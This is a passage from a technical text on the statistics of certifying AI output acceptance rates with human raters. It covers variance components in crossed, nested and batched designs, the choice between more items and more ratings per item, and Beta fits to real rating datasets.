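Suppose an evaluator collects two ratings for each of a very large number of outputs from system A, B or C, and fits a single Beta distribution of acceptance rates to them. All three systems have a mean acceptance rate of 0.9 and a variance of 0.0025, so the fit is Beta(31.5, 3.5) in each case. This implies that 56 percent of outputs are accepted by at least 90 percent of raters, although the true shares are 20, 50 and 80 percent.

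Only the mean and variance come from the ratings, and the rest of the distribution follows from the assumed Beta shape. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around 56 percent without making the estimate more accurate, because the calculation assumes that the shape is correct. For systems A and C, a large enough sample would almost certainly produce an interval that excludes the true share.

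A mixture of several Beta distributions can take more shapes than a single one, but it is usable only with enough ratings. A mixture of H distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so by the moment limit, determining them requires at least that many ratings per output. Two ratings are just enough for one Beta distribution, and five are enough for a mixture of two.

The program's choice of a single Beta distribution is weak evidence that the true distribution has that shape. In the experiments by Tironi and colleagues, it chose one component in 95 percent of cases. On the 3,600 graduate-level questions, it always chose one component with five attempts per question, but chose two or more in 75 percent of cases with 35 or more attempts. Five attempts were too few to detect the additional structure.

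Lord had similar trouble with an earlier assumption, a Beta distribution with adjustable upper and lower limits. It fit many tests well when the estimated limits stayed between 0 and 1. When a limit fell outside that range and Lord set it to 0 or 1, the fit was often poor. A system with many outputs that almost everybody accepts might cause this problem at the upper limit.

An assumed distribution of acceptance rates across outputs is still useful for planning a study or comparing versions of a system, where an approximate answer is often good enough. For a certificate, the evaluator would need to show that the assumed distribution is accurate near 90 percent acceptance. That takes many ratings for each of many outputs, and an evaluator who has those can certify the share of outputs that reach 90 percent without assuming a distribution.

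## Crossed and nested designs and their variance components

An evaluator can collect 3,000 ratings from 30 people who each judge the same 100 outputs, or from 3,000 people who each judge a different output. The second sample can estimate average acceptance five times as precisely because it includes more outputs and more people, and people differ in how easily they accept outputs.

### Outputs, raters and the remainder

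Pick a random output and a random rater, and record 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. This rating has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ), which is 0.09 when μ is 0.9. As before, p_i is the share of raters who would accept output i. Let q_j be the share of outputs that rater j would accept, which measures how lenient the rater is. Every rating is then a sum of four parts:

rating = μ + (p_i − μ) + (q_j − μ) + e_ij.

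The remainder e_ij is whatever the output's popularity and the rater's leniency don't explain, such as one person's dislike of a joke that most people enjoy, or a slip of the finger. It averages zero over all raters for each output, and over all outputs for each rater. As long as the evaluator draws outputs and raters independently, the last three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

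μ(1 − μ) = σ²_o + σ²_r + σ²_e.

Here σ²_o is the variance of p_i across outputs, σ²_r is the variance of q_j across raters, and σ²_e is the variance of the remainder. Statisticians call these variance components.

The three ten-by-ten tables at the start each have a total variance of 0.09. This variance is all in σ²_o when there is one bad output, all in σ²_r when there is one strict rater, and all in σ²_e when the rejections are scattered, because every output and every rater then has an acceptance rate of 0.9.

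### The standard error of 3,000 ratings

The mean of n uncorrelated terms has 1/n of the variance of a single term. In a crossed design, the overall average contains the deviations of N outputs, K raters and N × K remainders, so its variance is

σ²_o/N + σ²_r/K + σ²_e/(N × K).

In a nested design, which has N × K raters in all, the earlier formula for separate raters applies, with σ²_r + σ²_e in place of E[p_i(1 − p_i)]:

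σ²_o/N + (σ²_r + σ²_e)/(N × K).

Both formulas divide the output component by the number of outputs, the rater component by the number of people, and the remainder by the total number of ratings. This rule works for any design in which every output gets the same number of ratings and every person rates the same number of outputs.

Suppose μ is 0.9 and the components are 0.01 for outputs, 0.02 for raters and 0.06 for the remainder. These values are only illustrative, and a later section covers measured ones. Here are five ways to collect 3,000 ratings:

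| Design | Outputs | People | Standard error | Observed acceptance needed to certify 90% (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: 30 people judge all 100 outputs | 100 | 30 | 0.028 | 94.6% |
| 30 people judge 100 different outputs each | 3,000 | 30 | 0.026 | 94.3% |
| Ten batches, each with 10 outputs and 30 people | 100 | 300 | 0.014 | 92.2% |
| Nested: 30 separate people for each of 100 outputs | 100 | 3,000 | 0.011 | 91.9% |
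| One rating per output, all from different people | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0055 | 90.9% |

In the crossed design, 85 percent of the variance comes from the term σ²_r/K, which doesn't depend on the number of outputs. Even if the same 30 people each judged a million outputs, the standard error would still be 0.026. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would calculate a standard error of 0.0055 for all five designs, and would often certify systems whose average acceptance is below 90 percent.

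In a crossed design with a fixed number of ratings, the standard error is smallest when the ratio of outputs to raters is σ²_o/σ²_r, here one to two. About 39 outputs and 77 raters would give a standard error of 0.023, which is lower than 0.028 but still twice that of the nested design.

Evaluators still use crossed designs because recruiting, screening and instructing 3,000 people costs much more than getting 100 ratings from each of 30.

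### One panel judging many outputs

If K randomly chosen people judge an output, its observed acceptance rate has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K whether or not they also judge other outputs. The earlier tests for a single output therefore work in both crossed and nested designs.

In a crossed design, however, the errors for different outputs tend to go in the same direction, because a lenient panel raises all the observed rates. The average covariance between two outputs' observed rates is σ²_r/K, and the average variance of each is (σ²_r + σ²_e)/K. With the components above, the errors have a correlation of about 0.02/0.08, or 0.25.

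Suppose, as an extreme case, that 11 percent of people reject every output and the rest accept every output, so each output has an acceptance rate of 0.89. An output passes if at least nine of ten raters accept it. With ten different raters for each output, about 70 percent of the outputs pass. With a single panel of ten rating every output, there is about a 70 percent chance that all the outputs pass, and otherwise none do. The expected number of passing outputs is the same in both designs, but we can learn almost nothing from one panel's count about how many outputs are good.

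The intersection-union test allows a shared panel, so a certificate for every output on a fixed list remains valid when the same people rate all the outputs. A shared panel can also make good lists much easier to certify. If 5 percent of people reject everything and the rest accept everything, all 100 outputs pass 81 percent of the time with a panel of 180. That takes 18,000 ratings, compared with 52,600 in the earlier calculation with separate raters. This reduction disappears if rejections are unrelated across outputs, because a person's verdict on one output then doesn't help predict their verdict on another.

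The share claim is more vulnerable to a shared panel, because the rule that 62 passes out of 62 certify a share of 95 percent assumed that each output had its own raters. Suppose slightly fewer than 95 percent of outputs are acceptable to everybody, and the same 10 percent of people reject all the others. The sample of 62 contains no bad outputs about 4 percent of the time. If it does contain some, there is about a 5 percent chance that a shared panel of 29 includes none of the people who reject them, in which case all the bad outputs pass together. The false claim therefore passes almost 9 percent of the time. With the more lenient tests with a 20 percent error rate per output, it would pass about 22 percent of the time.

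A slightly larger study corrects this. If 35 people all accept each of 72 randomly sampled outputs, the evaluator can certify the share claim no matter how much the raters' judgments overlap. If the claim is false, the chance that the sample contains no bad outputs is at most 2.5 percent. If the sample does contain a bad output, the chance that all 35 people accept it is only about 2.5 percent. This design takes 2,520 ratings from 35 people, compared with 1,798 ratings from 1,798 people when every output has its own raters.

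Crossing also helps an evaluator find out which of two outputs people prefer. A strict rater lowers both outputs' rates equally, so the strictness cancels out of the difference. The average variance of that difference is 2σ²_e/K in a crossed design and 2(σ²_r + σ²_e)/K in a nested one. With the components above, 30 raters who judge both outputs give as precise a comparison as 40 separate raters for each output.

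### Estimating the components

A crossed table contains enough information to estimate all three components. Here five people judge four outputs:

```
              A     B     C     D     E      Rate

Output 1      1     1     1     1     1      1.00
Output 2      1     1     1     1     0      0.80
Output 3      1     1     1     1     0      0.80
Output 4      1     1     1     0     0      0.60

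Rate        1.00  1.00  1.00  0.75  0.25     0.80
```

The calculation starts with three mean squares. The mean square for outputs, MS_o, is 0.133, which is K times the sample variance of the output rates. The mean square for raters, MS_r, is 0.425, which is N times the sample variance of the rater rates. The mean square for the remainder, MS_e, is 0.092, which is the sum of the squared residuals after removing output and rater effects, divided by (N − 1)(K − 1).

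Remainders make the row and column averages vary even when all outputs are equally good and all raters equally lenient. On average, MS_o therefore equals Kσ²_o + σ²_e, MS_r equals Nσ²_r + σ²_e, and MS_e equals σ²_e. Solving for the components gives

- outputs: (0.133 − 0.092)/5 = 0.008,
- raters: (0.425 − 0.092)/4 = 0.083,
- remainder: 0.092.

The estimated variance of the overall average is (MS_o + MS_r − MS_e)/(N × K), which gives a standard error of 0.15. Treating the 20 ratings as independent would give 0.09. A table this small gives very rough estimates of the components. Sometimes an estimate is negative, for example when the output rates differ less than the remainders alone would usually cause. Evaluators generally replace a negative estimate with zero.

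*How Far Are We?* (2026) uses the same three mean squares to calculate an intraclass correlation for scores of mathematical modeling reports. This correlation is σ²_o/(σ²_o + σ²_r + σ²_e). It would be only 0.11 in the 3,000-rating example, where most of the variation comes from the rater and residual components.

Counting pairs of acceptances gives the same estimates. In the small table, two different people both accept the same output in 62.5 percent of possible pairs. The same person accepts two different outputs in 70 percent of pairs, and two ratings that share neither a person nor an output are both acceptances in 61.7 percent. The output component is 0.625 − 0.617 = 0.008, and the rater component is 0.700 − 0.617 = 0.083.

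Statisticians who evaluate medical imaging devices use this approach. In their multi-reader multi-case studies, several doctors, called readers, interpret images from many patients, called cases. As Song, Xu and Xiong explain in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, Gallas, Pennello and Myers extended the method to yes-or-no decisions in 2007. The variance of the average is a weighted sum of four quantities, one each for pairs of readings that share a reader, a case, both or neither. The method needs no model of how readers or cases differ, though its estimates may be less stable than those of methods that use one.

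Song and colleagues also warn about the logistic mixed model, a popular model for yes-or-no data. It adds the effects of outputs and raters on a logit scale and converts the sum into a probability. Some analysts convert only the model's central value. This gives the acceptance rate for a typical output and a typical rater, which can be far from the average acceptance rate. If the combined effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, a central value of 90 percent corresponds to an average of about 80 percent.

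Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the readers and cases to see how much the average varies. It fails when the observed rate is close to 100 percent, because the resamples may show no variation. Mean squares have the same problem, since a table without rejections gives an estimated standard error of zero.

In that situation an evaluator can instead use an exact test on ratings that have no rater or output in common. From a table with 100 outputs and 30 raters, the evaluator can choose a set of 30 such ratings before seeing the results. These ratings are independent, so if μ were below 0.9, all 30 would be acceptances less than 4.3 percent of the time. Thirty acceptances are therefore enough to certify the average, although the test ignores the other 2,970 ratings.

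### Components that a design cannot separate

In a nested design with at least two ratings per output, the evaluator can estimate σ²_o and the sum σ²_r + σ²_e but can't split the sum, because a strict rater's single rejection looks like any other. This doesn't affect the estimate of the average, since the nested formula needs only the sum, but it prevents the evaluator from using the results to predict how precise a crossed design would be. With only one rating per output, the evaluator can't isolate σ²_o either.

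Sparse data can reveal differences between raters if the raters judge overlapping sets of outputs. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits two models to crowdsourced ratings of dialogues, with about five raters per dialogue. One model leaves differences in rater leniency in the residual, and the other estimates them separately.

Even a fully crossed table can't show whether a rejection reflects a stable taste or a momentary lapse unless the same person rates the same output more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) asked AI judges for three scores for each answer. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored responses, so the judges looked almost perfectly consistent. Human raters may likewise repeat an answer they remember.

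### Batches and the imaging studies

A batched design falls between a single panel and separate raters for every output. The evaluator randomly divides the outputs and the raters into groups, and each group of raters judges only its own group of outputs. Medical statisticians call this a split-plot design. Each batch is a small crossed table, so the design still allows estimates of all three variance components. In the 3,000-rating example, ten batches reduced the standard error from 0.028 to 0.014, with 300 raters instead of the nested design's 3,000.

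Raters who share a batch still make the average less precise than separate raters would. Pandita and colleagues found in simulations that distinct rater groups working on isolated batches added variance, which evaluators had to offset with more ratings.

In imaging studies, whether a crossed or a split-plot design is better depends on what is held fixed. According to Song and colleagues, a crossed design has the most statistical power for a fixed number of readers and cases. This is because it collects more readings from them. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) proved in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that a split-plot design can be more precise with the same number of readers and readings. It spreads those readings over more cases.

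Under the rule for acceptance rates, the extra ratings in a crossed design may add little precision. With 100 outputs and 30 raters, a crossed design takes 3,000 ratings and has a standard error of 0.028. Ten batches, each with ten outputs and three raters, take only 300 ratings and have a standard error of 0.031. The other 2,700 ratings reduce only the remainder term, which was already small.

Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, gives an example from a study of mammograms called VIPER. In the part of the study with few cancers, 20 readers worked in four groups. Gallas compared this design with a fully crossed one:

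| Measure | Four groups: standard error | Four groups: cases | Crossed: standard error | Crossed: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that readers flag) | 0.038 | 80 | 0.056 | 30 |
| Specificity (share of other cases that readers clear) | 0.040 | 308 | 0.039 | 308 |

The grouped design estimated sensitivity more precisely than the crossed one, even though each reader saw 20 cancers instead of 30, because it included more cancers in total. For specificity, both designs used the same 308 cases, but the grouped design reached almost the same standard error with half as many readings (3,080 instead of 6,160).

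In these studies, readers are expensive and cases with a confirmed diagnosis are in limited supply. An AI developer can usually generate outputs almost for free, so the extra cases that a split-plot design requires are much less of an obstacle. Adding outputs does not address differences between raters, however, so the developer may also have to recruit more raters.

Gallas recommends at least three readers per case, so that the study can estimate how much readers vary. In *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis tested three methods of analyzing split-plot studies and found that all had proper error rates and similar power. An evaluator who switches to batches can therefore still get valid standard errors.

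### Pilot studies and design studies

To choose a design, an evaluator needs at least rough values for the components. In generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that Brennan describes, the evaluator first runs a pilot study, or G study, to estimate the components from a small sample, preferably a crossed one. In a design study, or D study, the evaluator then uses these estimates in the variance formula to calculate the precision of other designs without collecting more ratings.

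Suppose a pilot gives the components used above and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.015. A crossed design would need at least 89 raters even with unlimited outputs, because 0.02/89 is just under 0.015². With 150 raters, 150 outputs would be enough, but that takes 22,500 ratings. If 500 people each judged a different output, the standard error would be 0.013 with 500 ratings. The pilot's components are estimates from a sample, so a careful evaluator would repeat the calculation with a larger rater component, especially if few people took part.

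*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this method to AI systems that judge whether chatbot answers are safe. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four chatbots, with different wordings of their instructions and repeated runs. About 94 percent of the ratings were "safe." Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the estimated average, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

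The design study compared 360 ways to spend the budget. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five wordings and three judges eight times cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

Messing also simulated the usual confidence intervals, which reflect only the choice of items. As the number of items grew, these intervals missed the true value more often, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of judges and instructions stayed the same.

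Whether differences between judges count as error depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only the average verdict of three named judges, their leniency is part of what the evaluator is measuring. Messing found that intervals designed to cover new judges were too wide for a fixed panel and contained the panel's true average 99 to 100 percent of the time. A claim about 90 percent of a population always has to allow for raters who weren't sampled, so the formula has to keep the rater term.

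### Comparing two systems

Developers often also want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Having the same people judge both versions removes differences in leniency from the comparison, just as it does when comparing two outputs. Gallas finds that imaging studies need more readers, cases and readings if they use different readers for each device.

Raters on a shared panel still differ in their preferences. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, a small panel may happen to favor one system. The variance component for the interaction between systems and raters measures this, and its contribution shrinks only as the number of raters grows.

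In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators judged the outputs of eight systems. A standard test on the annotators' average scores, which treated only the items as a sample, found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When the test treated the annotators as a sample too, none differed significantly. The annotators also disagreed about the direction of the difference in 23 of the 28 pairs. The lack of significant differences in the second test doesn't show that the systems are equally good, since three annotators are too few to detect anything but a large and consistent difference.

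Anand studied the same problem using nine AI judges and 350,000 scores on several benchmarks. One measure was reliability, the share of the variance in systems' scores that comes from real differences between the systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, a reliability of 0.75 required 77 tasks with one judge or 30 tasks with two. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of tasks.

The result depends on the question judges answer. When Anand's judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, the interaction between systems and judges almost disappeared, and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators who use such comparisons should show each pair in both orders.

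## Experiments on how to divide ratings between outputs and raters

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 ratings can collect one rating for each of 1,000 outputs, or 20 ratings for each of 50. Researchers have studied this choice mainly for evaluations that compare systems, and their advice conflicts. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) recommend one label per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and evaluators often need more than ten.

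Korn and Welty compare the choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. If the thousand meals are all different, the first plan estimates average quality much more precisely. With the illustrative variance components from the previous section, its standard error is 0.009, compared with 0.035 for the second plan. But the second plan provides far more information about each meal, because 20 people try it instead of one.

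### One label per item

Dorner and Hardt considered how to find out which of two classifiers is right more often. The classifiers sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments, and the evaluator buys the test labels from crowdworkers, who sometimes make mistakes. Many benchmark designers buy three or five labels per item and use the majority label, which is more reliable but leaves money for fewer items. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

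Suppose two classifiers are right 80 and 70 percent of the time, each label is right 75 percent of the time, and all errors are independent. With 600 labels, an evaluator who labels 600 items once each will pick the better classifier about 97.5 percent of the time. With three labels per item, the majority label is right 84 percent of the time, but the labels cover only 200 items, and the chance of picking the better classifier falls to about 94 percent.

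We can see why by scoring each item 1 if its label agrees only with the better classifier, −1 if it agrees only with the worse one, and 0 if the classifiers agree with each other. The evaluator chooses correctly if the total is positive. If labels are right with probability q and the classifiers' accuracies differ by ε, the average score is (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies this average by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. But the same number of labels then covers only a third as many items, which makes the random error of the average about √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large. The random error therefore grows more than the average score, so the evaluator is less likely to choose correctly.

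A rigorous proof has to compare the actual chances of error, and Hoeffding's inequality gives only upper limits on them. Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact exponential rate at which the chance of error shrinks. If an item scores 1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, the chance of choosing wrongly after n items shrinks roughly like

(2√(xy) + z)^n.

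In the example, this means an evaluator with a large budget who buys three labels per item needs about 58 percent more labels to reach the same chance of error as one who buys a single label per item. The theorem covers only large budgets, so Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, including very small samples. One label per item always did at least as well, apart from tiny differences that they attribute to rounding.

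The theorem assumes that crowdworkers are more likely to be right than wrong about each item. It can fail if label errors favor the worse classifier, for example because its developers trained it on part of the test set. It can also fail if majority voting improves the labels mostly on items that only the better classifier gets right. The theorem also assumes that new items cost almost nothing, which is true of short chatbot replies but not of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

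Dorner and Hardt make another exception for evaluators who care more about a classifier's exact accuracy than about which classifier is better. In the example, the two classifiers have true accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, but single labels agree with them only 65 and 60 percent of the time. Single labels therefore rank the classifiers correctly but greatly underestimate both accuracies. Estimates of average acceptance don't have this problem, because a rater who rejects a popular output is expressing an opinion, not mislabeling it.

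### Rankings of translation systems

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same recommendation from real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in English–German and English–Chinese translations of 181 documents, with three translators judging every translation. They produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments.

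Riley and colleagues used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies. They measured stability as the probability that a second study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. With the same number of ratings, studies that used one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies that used two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

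Having one person judge all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings, compared with assigning translations to raters without any grouping. This fits the earlier point that a shared rater's strictness cancels out when systems are compared.

The translators agreed much more about averages than about single documents. For English–Chinese, the correlation between two translators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a typical document, but 0.85 when the rankings used all the documents that both had judged. A study can therefore rank systems reliably even if a different rater would judge individual translations differently.

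Riley and colleagues caution that they had at most three ratings per translation and that their raters were experts, so the results may not apply to less experienced raters. They also studied only rankings, not the absolute quality of any one system.

### More than ten raters per item

The opposite advice comes mostly from simulations. In Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, the simulator works in four steps:

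1. Generate K human responses to each of N items, using distributions that resemble a real dataset.
2. Generate K responses per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A imitates the humans perfectly.
3. Generate K responses per item for model B after mixing random noise into each item's distribution.
4. Score both models against the human responses and calculate a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

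The simulations make Model A better by design, so a well-planned study should produce a p-value below 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. They used between 100 and 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 per item, and drew on five datasets: toxic comments, the DICES chatbot conversations, the D3code collection that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness, and two sets of answers to questions about job-related tweets.

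The models' scores came from four metrics. Accuracy compares only the most common response to each item. Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence use different formulas to measure how far a model's whole distribution of responses is from the human one. The fourth metric, wins, counts the items on which one model comes closer to the humans than the other.

Here are the smallest budgets that gave significant results when model B contained 30 percent noise, with the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value:

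| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one metric, usually with more than ten per item. For accuracy, though, one or two ratings per item mostly worked best, as Dorner and Hardt would expect. The exception was a dataset with 12 possible answers, and their theorem covers only two. In simulations with made-up, unbalanced categories, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy rose from 1 with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Ratings that only accept or reject an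 output have two possible answers, so they are at the low end of this range.

Another simulation kept the total at 2,500 ratings of toxic comments. Model A, the better model, won the comparison on accuracy 86 percent of the time with 2,500 items rated once each, 65 percent of the time with 250 items rated ten times each, and 41 percent of the time with 25 items rated 100 times each. Ties probably explain part of the drop, since they are common with so few items. On total variation, model A won 86, 77 and 82 percent of the time with the same three splits, and 87 percent with ten items rated 250 times each.

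The best designs for total variation use very few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. This is enough because the simulator adds noise to model B's responses to every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. A real system may do badly only in one language or on one kind of request, which a sample of eight outputs could easily miss.

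The recommended number of ratings also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. At the same budgets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. An evaluator who wants to know how large a difference is might therefore choose fewer ratings per item than one who only wants to detect it.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used a similar simulator for ratings on a numerical scale, with distributions based on seven datasets. They concluded that 5 to 10 responses per item are not enough for many common metrics, and that up to 100 can be worthwhile. One of their metrics was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. With 1,000 items, this metric gave a significant result only with at least 25 raters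 per item.

Detecting small differences between models requires many ratings. For toxic comments, halving the difference raised the required number of ratings from 500 to 2,000, and halving it again raised the number to 10,000. For a set of tweets about Brexit, even 100,000 ratings weren't enough to detect the smallest difference.

### Why the metric matters

Accuracy behaves like an average, with each item adding one hit or miss. More ratings of an item help only if they change its majority label, but adding items reduces the error from having sampled only some of the possible items. The variance formulas in the previous section imply that average acceptance works the same way.

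Metrics that compare distributions need a good estimate of each item's distribution, and with only one rating per item they can favor the wrong model. Suppose 80 percent of people accept an output. Model A predicts acceptance 80 percent of the time, which is correct, and model B predicts it 90 percent of the time. With one human rating and one prediction from each model, A's prediction differs from the human rating 32 percent of the time and B's only 26 percent, so B looks better. With 100 ratings and 100 predictions from each model, the predicted acceptance rate differs from the human rate by an average of about 0.045 for A and 0.10 for B, so A looks clearly better.

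Collecting more ratings per output corrects this error, which explains why using many raters per output often works best when the metric is total variation or mean absolute error. Collecting one rating for each of a million similar outputs wouldn't correct it, because every comparison has the same bias toward B.

Homan and colleagues give a related argument that the wins metric should favor more items. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, a slight change in A's error usually leaves A the winner, so extra ratings of that item add little. Their results only partly support this, because for medium-sized differences, 100 responses per item gave the lowest p-value for wins in six of the seven datasets.

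A separate research group, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), found the same need for many ratings per item when studying disagreement itself. *More Labels or Cases?* used 1,514 pairs of sentences with 100 labels each. Annotators had labeled the second sentence as definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. Their model inferred each pair's underlying class from how the annotators voted. It recovered the boundaries between classes reasonably well from a few pairs with many labels, but failed with many pairs and a few labels each. The dataset deliberately includes many ambiguous pairs, so clearer material might need fewer labels.

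The two kinds of advice are therefore mostly compatible. An evaluator who wants a mean should generally rate more outputs, while one who wants to know how raters split on each output needs more raters per output.

### When the same people rate many items

Neither simulator kept track of who gave each rating. In a later May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings in two ways. In the first, they drew items and raters separately and used each chosen rater's ratings of all the chosen items, so a strict rater could affect the whole simulated study. In the second, they drew new raters for every item, so strict and lenient raters mostly canceled out.

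They tried both methods on the 350 DICES conversations, which all the raters had judged. With 5,000 ratings, and random changes to 30 percent of the worse model's responses, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when they tracked raters across items and 0.019 when they didn't. Ignoring the repeated raters would thus make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The gap was larger when only 20 percent of the responses were changed. Accuracy then reached significance with 25,000 ratings if rater identity was ignored, but not even with 50,000 if it was tracked.

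In the toxicity dataset, the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling kept these batches together, the required budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings with accuracy as the metric. With mean absolute error, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. The figure of 20 is hard to interpret because each comment had only five real raters, so the resampling had to reuse them. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling from small groups is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings.

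Dorner and Hardt's theorem likewise assumes an independently drawn rater for every label, so it doesn't support having one person rate everything.

Tracking raters doesn't explain every difference between the studies. For accuracy on DICES, the best number of ratings per item was 40 in the resampling study, whether or not it tracked raters, but only 1 in *Forest vs Tree*. The studies generated the responses and the worse model's errors differently, which may explain the gap. The optimal numbers are therefore best treated as rough guides. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, July 2026) still listed collecting new data to test the simulator's predictions as future work.

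### From comparing models to certifying one

All these allocation experiments measure how well a study can tell models or systems apart. None of them certifies that acceptance is at least 90 percent. A study could show with high confidence that one chatbot is better than another even if people accept only 60 percent of the better one's answers.

The best design for a comparison can also be useless for a certificate. A design with about eight items and 120 ratings each worked well for total variation on toxic comments. But if every rater rejects the same tenth of a system's outputs and accepts the rest, a random sample of eight has a 43 percent chance of containing none of the rejected outputs. All 960 ratings would then be acceptances, although average acceptance is only 90 percent. The sample is also far smaller than the 59 outputs needed for the share claim.

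Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings among types of prompts, rather than between outputs and raters. Raters choose the better of two models' responses, and the evaluator wants to detect whether they prefer one model overall. If the difference between the models is spread evenly over the prompt types, no plan does substantially better than dividing the ratings in proportion to how common each type is. If the difference is concentrated in a few types, it helps to test all types briefly and then use the remaining ratings on the most informative ones.

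A similar two-stage search could help a developer find bad outputs before trying to certify a system. But the second stage overrepresents certain prompts, so the plain average of its ratings would be a biased estimate of average acceptance in normal use. The evaluator would have to reweight the ratings or draw a new random sample.

A claim about an individual output requires enough ratings to test whether at least 90 percent of people would accept it. Even 100 ratings per output, the high end of what Homan and colleagues suggest, may be too few. With 100 ratings, an output can have at most four rejections and still pass, so one that 95 percent of people accept would pass only 44 percent of the time.

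## How much outputs and raters differ in real data

The less outputs differ in acceptance, the more we can infer about each one from the average. The Beta distributions used so far were made-up examples, but researchers have also fitted Beta distributions to real ratings.

### Three fitted distributions

For the simulations in *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to ratings of toxic comments and of possibly offensive text in D3code. Ratings of the DICES chatbot conversations can be "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", so they fitted a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two categories. Merging "unsure" with one of the other categories reduces the Dirichlet to a Beta.

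The figures in this table follow from the fitted parameters. Accepting an item here means judging it not toxic, not offensive or safe.

| Ratings | Acceptance rates | Mean | Standard deviation | Items above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Beta(1.37, 1.33) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 6.7% |
| D3code | Beta(6.08, 2.88) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| DICES, "unsure" counted as rejection | Beta(5.22, 3.61) | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1.1% |
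| DICES, "unsure" counted as acceptance | Beta(6.08, 2.75) | 0.69 | 0.15 | 5.6% |

D3code has a much higher average acceptance rate than the toxic comments, but a smaller share of its items reach 90 percent, because the comments differ more from each other. The comments' acceptance rates are spread almost evenly, and nearly everybody accepts some comments and calls about as many toxic. The D3code items cluster around two-thirds acceptance, and few are close to either extreme.

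The reversal depends on which category the first number in each pair refers to, and Pandita and colleagues don't specify this. For DICES, the category has to be "safe", because the first parameter implies that 59 percent of ratings fall in it, and Aroyo and colleagues counted just over 60 percent safe ratings. If the first number for D3code also refers to the acceptable category, the reversal holds. If it refers to "offensive", average acceptance in D3code is only 32 percent and practically no item reaches 90 percent, so the toxic comments score higher on both measures. The order hardly matters for the toxic comments, because their two parameters are nearly equal.

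In DICES, counting "unsure" as acceptance raises mean acceptance by 10 percentage points and increases the number of conversations with acceptance above 0.9 from about 4 to about 20 of the 350. The fit somewhat exaggerates these increases because it implies that 10 percent of ratings are "unsure", when the true figure is 6 percent.

The shares above 0.9 are less reliable than the means. Pandita and colleagues checked each fit by comparing its overall category frequencies with the data, and found an average error of at most 2.3 percentage points for these three datasets. A fit can pass that check and still have the wrong shape near 0.9. The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment, which determine only five moments, so the 6.7 percent depends heavily on the assumed Beta shape. DICES has 104 raters per conversation, which would allow a much better check.

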